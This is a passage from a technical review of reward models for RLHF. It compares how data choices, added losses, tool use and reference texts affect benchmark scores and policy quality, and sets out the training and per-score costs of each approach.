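The fairest comparison is between the two Llama models. The newer one has less than half as many parameters and uses the same loss, but its average score is 8 points higher. Most of that gain probably comes from the data, although the two language models aren't identical. On RewardBench alone, they look equally good.

The Skywork researchers also compared several variants of the Gemma model trained with altered losses. All had lower averages than the original, though some did better on RewardBench. The researchers warn that this result applies only to that family of models. It is compatible with the gains from GRM, whose extra loss helped most when pairs were scarce.

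Ivison and colleagues found a similar pattern in policies. With DPO, the average score over all their tests ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, depending on the dataset. When they compared DPO and PPO on the same pairs from five datasets, PPO scored an average of only 0.7 points higher.

They also compared two kinds of label on the same answers. UltraFeedback gives each answer an overall score and separate scores for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. The policy averaged 61.0 when the preferred answer was chosen by the average of the separate scores, and 60.3 when it was chosen by the overall score. Because the answers were the same, this is a clean test of fine-grained labels, and it shows a modest gain of 0.7 points.

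### Better benchmark scores and better policies

Developers want a reward model that trains good policies, and a high benchmark score is only indirect evidence that it will. Ivison and colleagues measured both benchmark scores and policy performance. They trained reward models of two sizes, either on UltraFeedback alone or on a mixture of six datasets, and used each one in PPO to train the same 13-billion-parameter policy.

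| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-N, average | PPO policy, average | PPO policy, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 62.2 | 53.0 |
| 13 billion, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 61.6 | 51.0 |
| 70 billion, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 62.8 | 58.0 |
| 70 billion, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 61.8 | 51.5 |

At the smaller size, the mixture raised the RewardBench score by almost 19 points, but the policy got slightly worse. The reward model that did best in the best-of-N test produced the best policy, but the one that did worst produced the second best, so this test isn't a reliable guide either.

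One possible reason is that all the PPO prompts came from UltraFeedback. The mixture may have trained the reward model to score many kinds of answers that the policy never produced. RewardBench also compares answers from different sources, while PPO needs a reward model that can distinguish similar answers from one policy.

Results from Wang and colleagues are more encouraging. They used PPO to train Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with their best reward model, which scored 94.1% on RewardBench after some further adjustment of its weights, and separately with an older one that scored 88.8%. The policy's Arena-Hard score rose from 55.7 to 58.6 with the better reward model and fell to 49.3 with the older one. But the two reward models differed in their labels, loss and underlying language model, and the policy trained with the better one also got a second round of PPO.

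The reinforcement learning algorithm mattered even more. With the same reward model, a simpler algorithm, REINFORCE, raised the Arena-Hard score to 85.0. Its answers were longer than PPO's, but the length-corrected AlpacaEval score also rose, from 43.8 to 57.6. A developer who tests reward models with a poorly suited algorithm could easily miss an improvement.

Wang and colleagues also kept the loss fixed and changed only the labels. They used DPO to train one policy on the collected preferences and another on pairs derived from the ratings. The first scored 52.8 on Arena-Hard and 40.4 on AlpacaEval, while the second scored 47.7 and 32.6. The same change of labels had changed the reward model's accuracy by only 0.8 points. This suggests that a small difference on a reward model benchmark can accompany a large difference between policies. Ivison and colleagues found the reverse, a large benchmark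 difference with a small difference between policies.

Language models graded most of these policies. Liu, Zeng and colleagues had similar doubts about their own scores. They reached 96.8% on RewardBench by filtering their data further, but withheld that model because they couldn't tell whether the reward had improved or the model had overfit to the benchmark.

### Themis and HAF-RM have similar losses

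The contrast between data and training becomes less clear when we look at the losses themselves. Liu, Shen and colleagues place Themis on one side of it and HAF-RM on the other, but both use a loss of the form

total loss = Bradley-Terry loss + α · text loss.

HAF-RM and Themis both use a text loss, which is the DPO loss in HAF-RM and the loss on the written tool trace in Themis. Themis therefore adds new evidence but also keeps training the network to predict words, and that training may be part of why HAF-RM and GRM work.

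Themis's lead over a plain reward model could therefore come from the tools, the text loss or both. A fair test would cross the two factors and train four reward models on the same pairs:

| Input | Bradley-Terry loss only | Bradley-Terry and text losses |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and answer | A | B |
| Prompt, answer and tool results | C | D |

For C, a program would have to run the tools and insert the results, because a model trained without a text loss can't learn to write tool calls. To keep the comparison fair, D would get its results the same way, and B and D would use the same text loss on the answers.

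C − A measures what the evidence adds, and B − A measures what the training change adds. The two overlap if the training change adds less when the evidence is available, which makes D − C smaller than B − A. For example, if accuracy is 70% for A, 74% for B, 78% for C and 79% for D, the text loss adds 4 points without the tools and only 1 point with them. A developer who already had the tool results would have little reason to add the text loss.

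Li and colleagues tested A and something close to D, while Liu, Shen and colleagues tested A and B. Wang and colleagues came closest to a full test, using the scaled loss as the training change and the ratings as the extra data. The two gains hardly overlapped, but that result doesn't settle how tools and text losses would combine, because ratings contain a different kind of information.

### What each change costs

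The table compares the main costs. "One reading" means that the reward model processes the prompt and answer once and writes nothing.

| Change | Annotation | Training | Computation per score | Outside services when scoring | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New loss on existing pairs (HAF-RM, GRM) | None | One run; HAF-RM also needs a reference model | One reading | None | Whatever the pairs cover |
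| Implicit step rewards | A right-or-wrong label per answer | One run | A reading by each of two models | None | Problems with known answers |
| Tools while labelling (Skywork-Reward-V2) | Human checks and language-model labels | Eight rounds, then 26 million pairs | One reading | None | General use, but not new facts |
| Tools while scoring (Themis, TIR-Judge) | Tool traces, or reliable labels | Imitation, reinforcement learning or both | Written reasoning and tool calls | Search, data services or a code interpreter | Claims the tools can check |
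| Reference texts (Fact-RLHF) | A text for each prompt | One run | One longer reading | None | Prompts with a reference |
| Separate checkers (RewardAgent) | None | None for the checkers | Several language-model calls | Search (optional) and a code interpreter | Facts and explicit instructions |
| Human error labels (Fine-Grained RLHF) | About six minutes per question | Three scorers | Three readings | None | Tasks with defined error types |
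| Sampled step labels (Math-Shepherd) | Eight sampled continuations per step | One run | One reading | None | Problems with known answers |
| Critic model (Text2Grad) | About $73 of GPT-4o labels for three tasks | One run | A written criticism | None | Summaries, programming and chat |

Training an ordinary reward model takes fairly little compute. Wang and colleagues used about 8 hours on a machine with eight high-end graphics cards to train one with 70 billion parameters, and 32 hours for the version that writes justifications. Training a policy took 50 hours with PPO and 64 with REINFORCE. An extra loss that added a few hours to the 8-hour run would make little difference to the developer.

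The cost per score matters more because it recurs throughout policy training. An ordinary reward model needs about as much computation to score an answer as a language model needs to write one token, while a judge that writes out its reasoning may have to write hundreds of tokens. If a search costs half a cent, checking both answers in 50,000 preference pairs would cost $500 once. Checking every answer in a PPO run with 100,000 answers would also cost $500, but the developer would pay that for every run, so 20 runs would cost $10,000.

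For most subjects, it therefore makes sense to use the tools while labelling and then train an ordinary reward model with the best available loss. Searching during scoring is worth the extra money when the policy will be asked about obscure or recent facts, since the reward model can't have learned them from its labels. A developer can save money by searching only for those questions, though RewardAgent lost much of its accuracy when a weak router chose the wrong checks.
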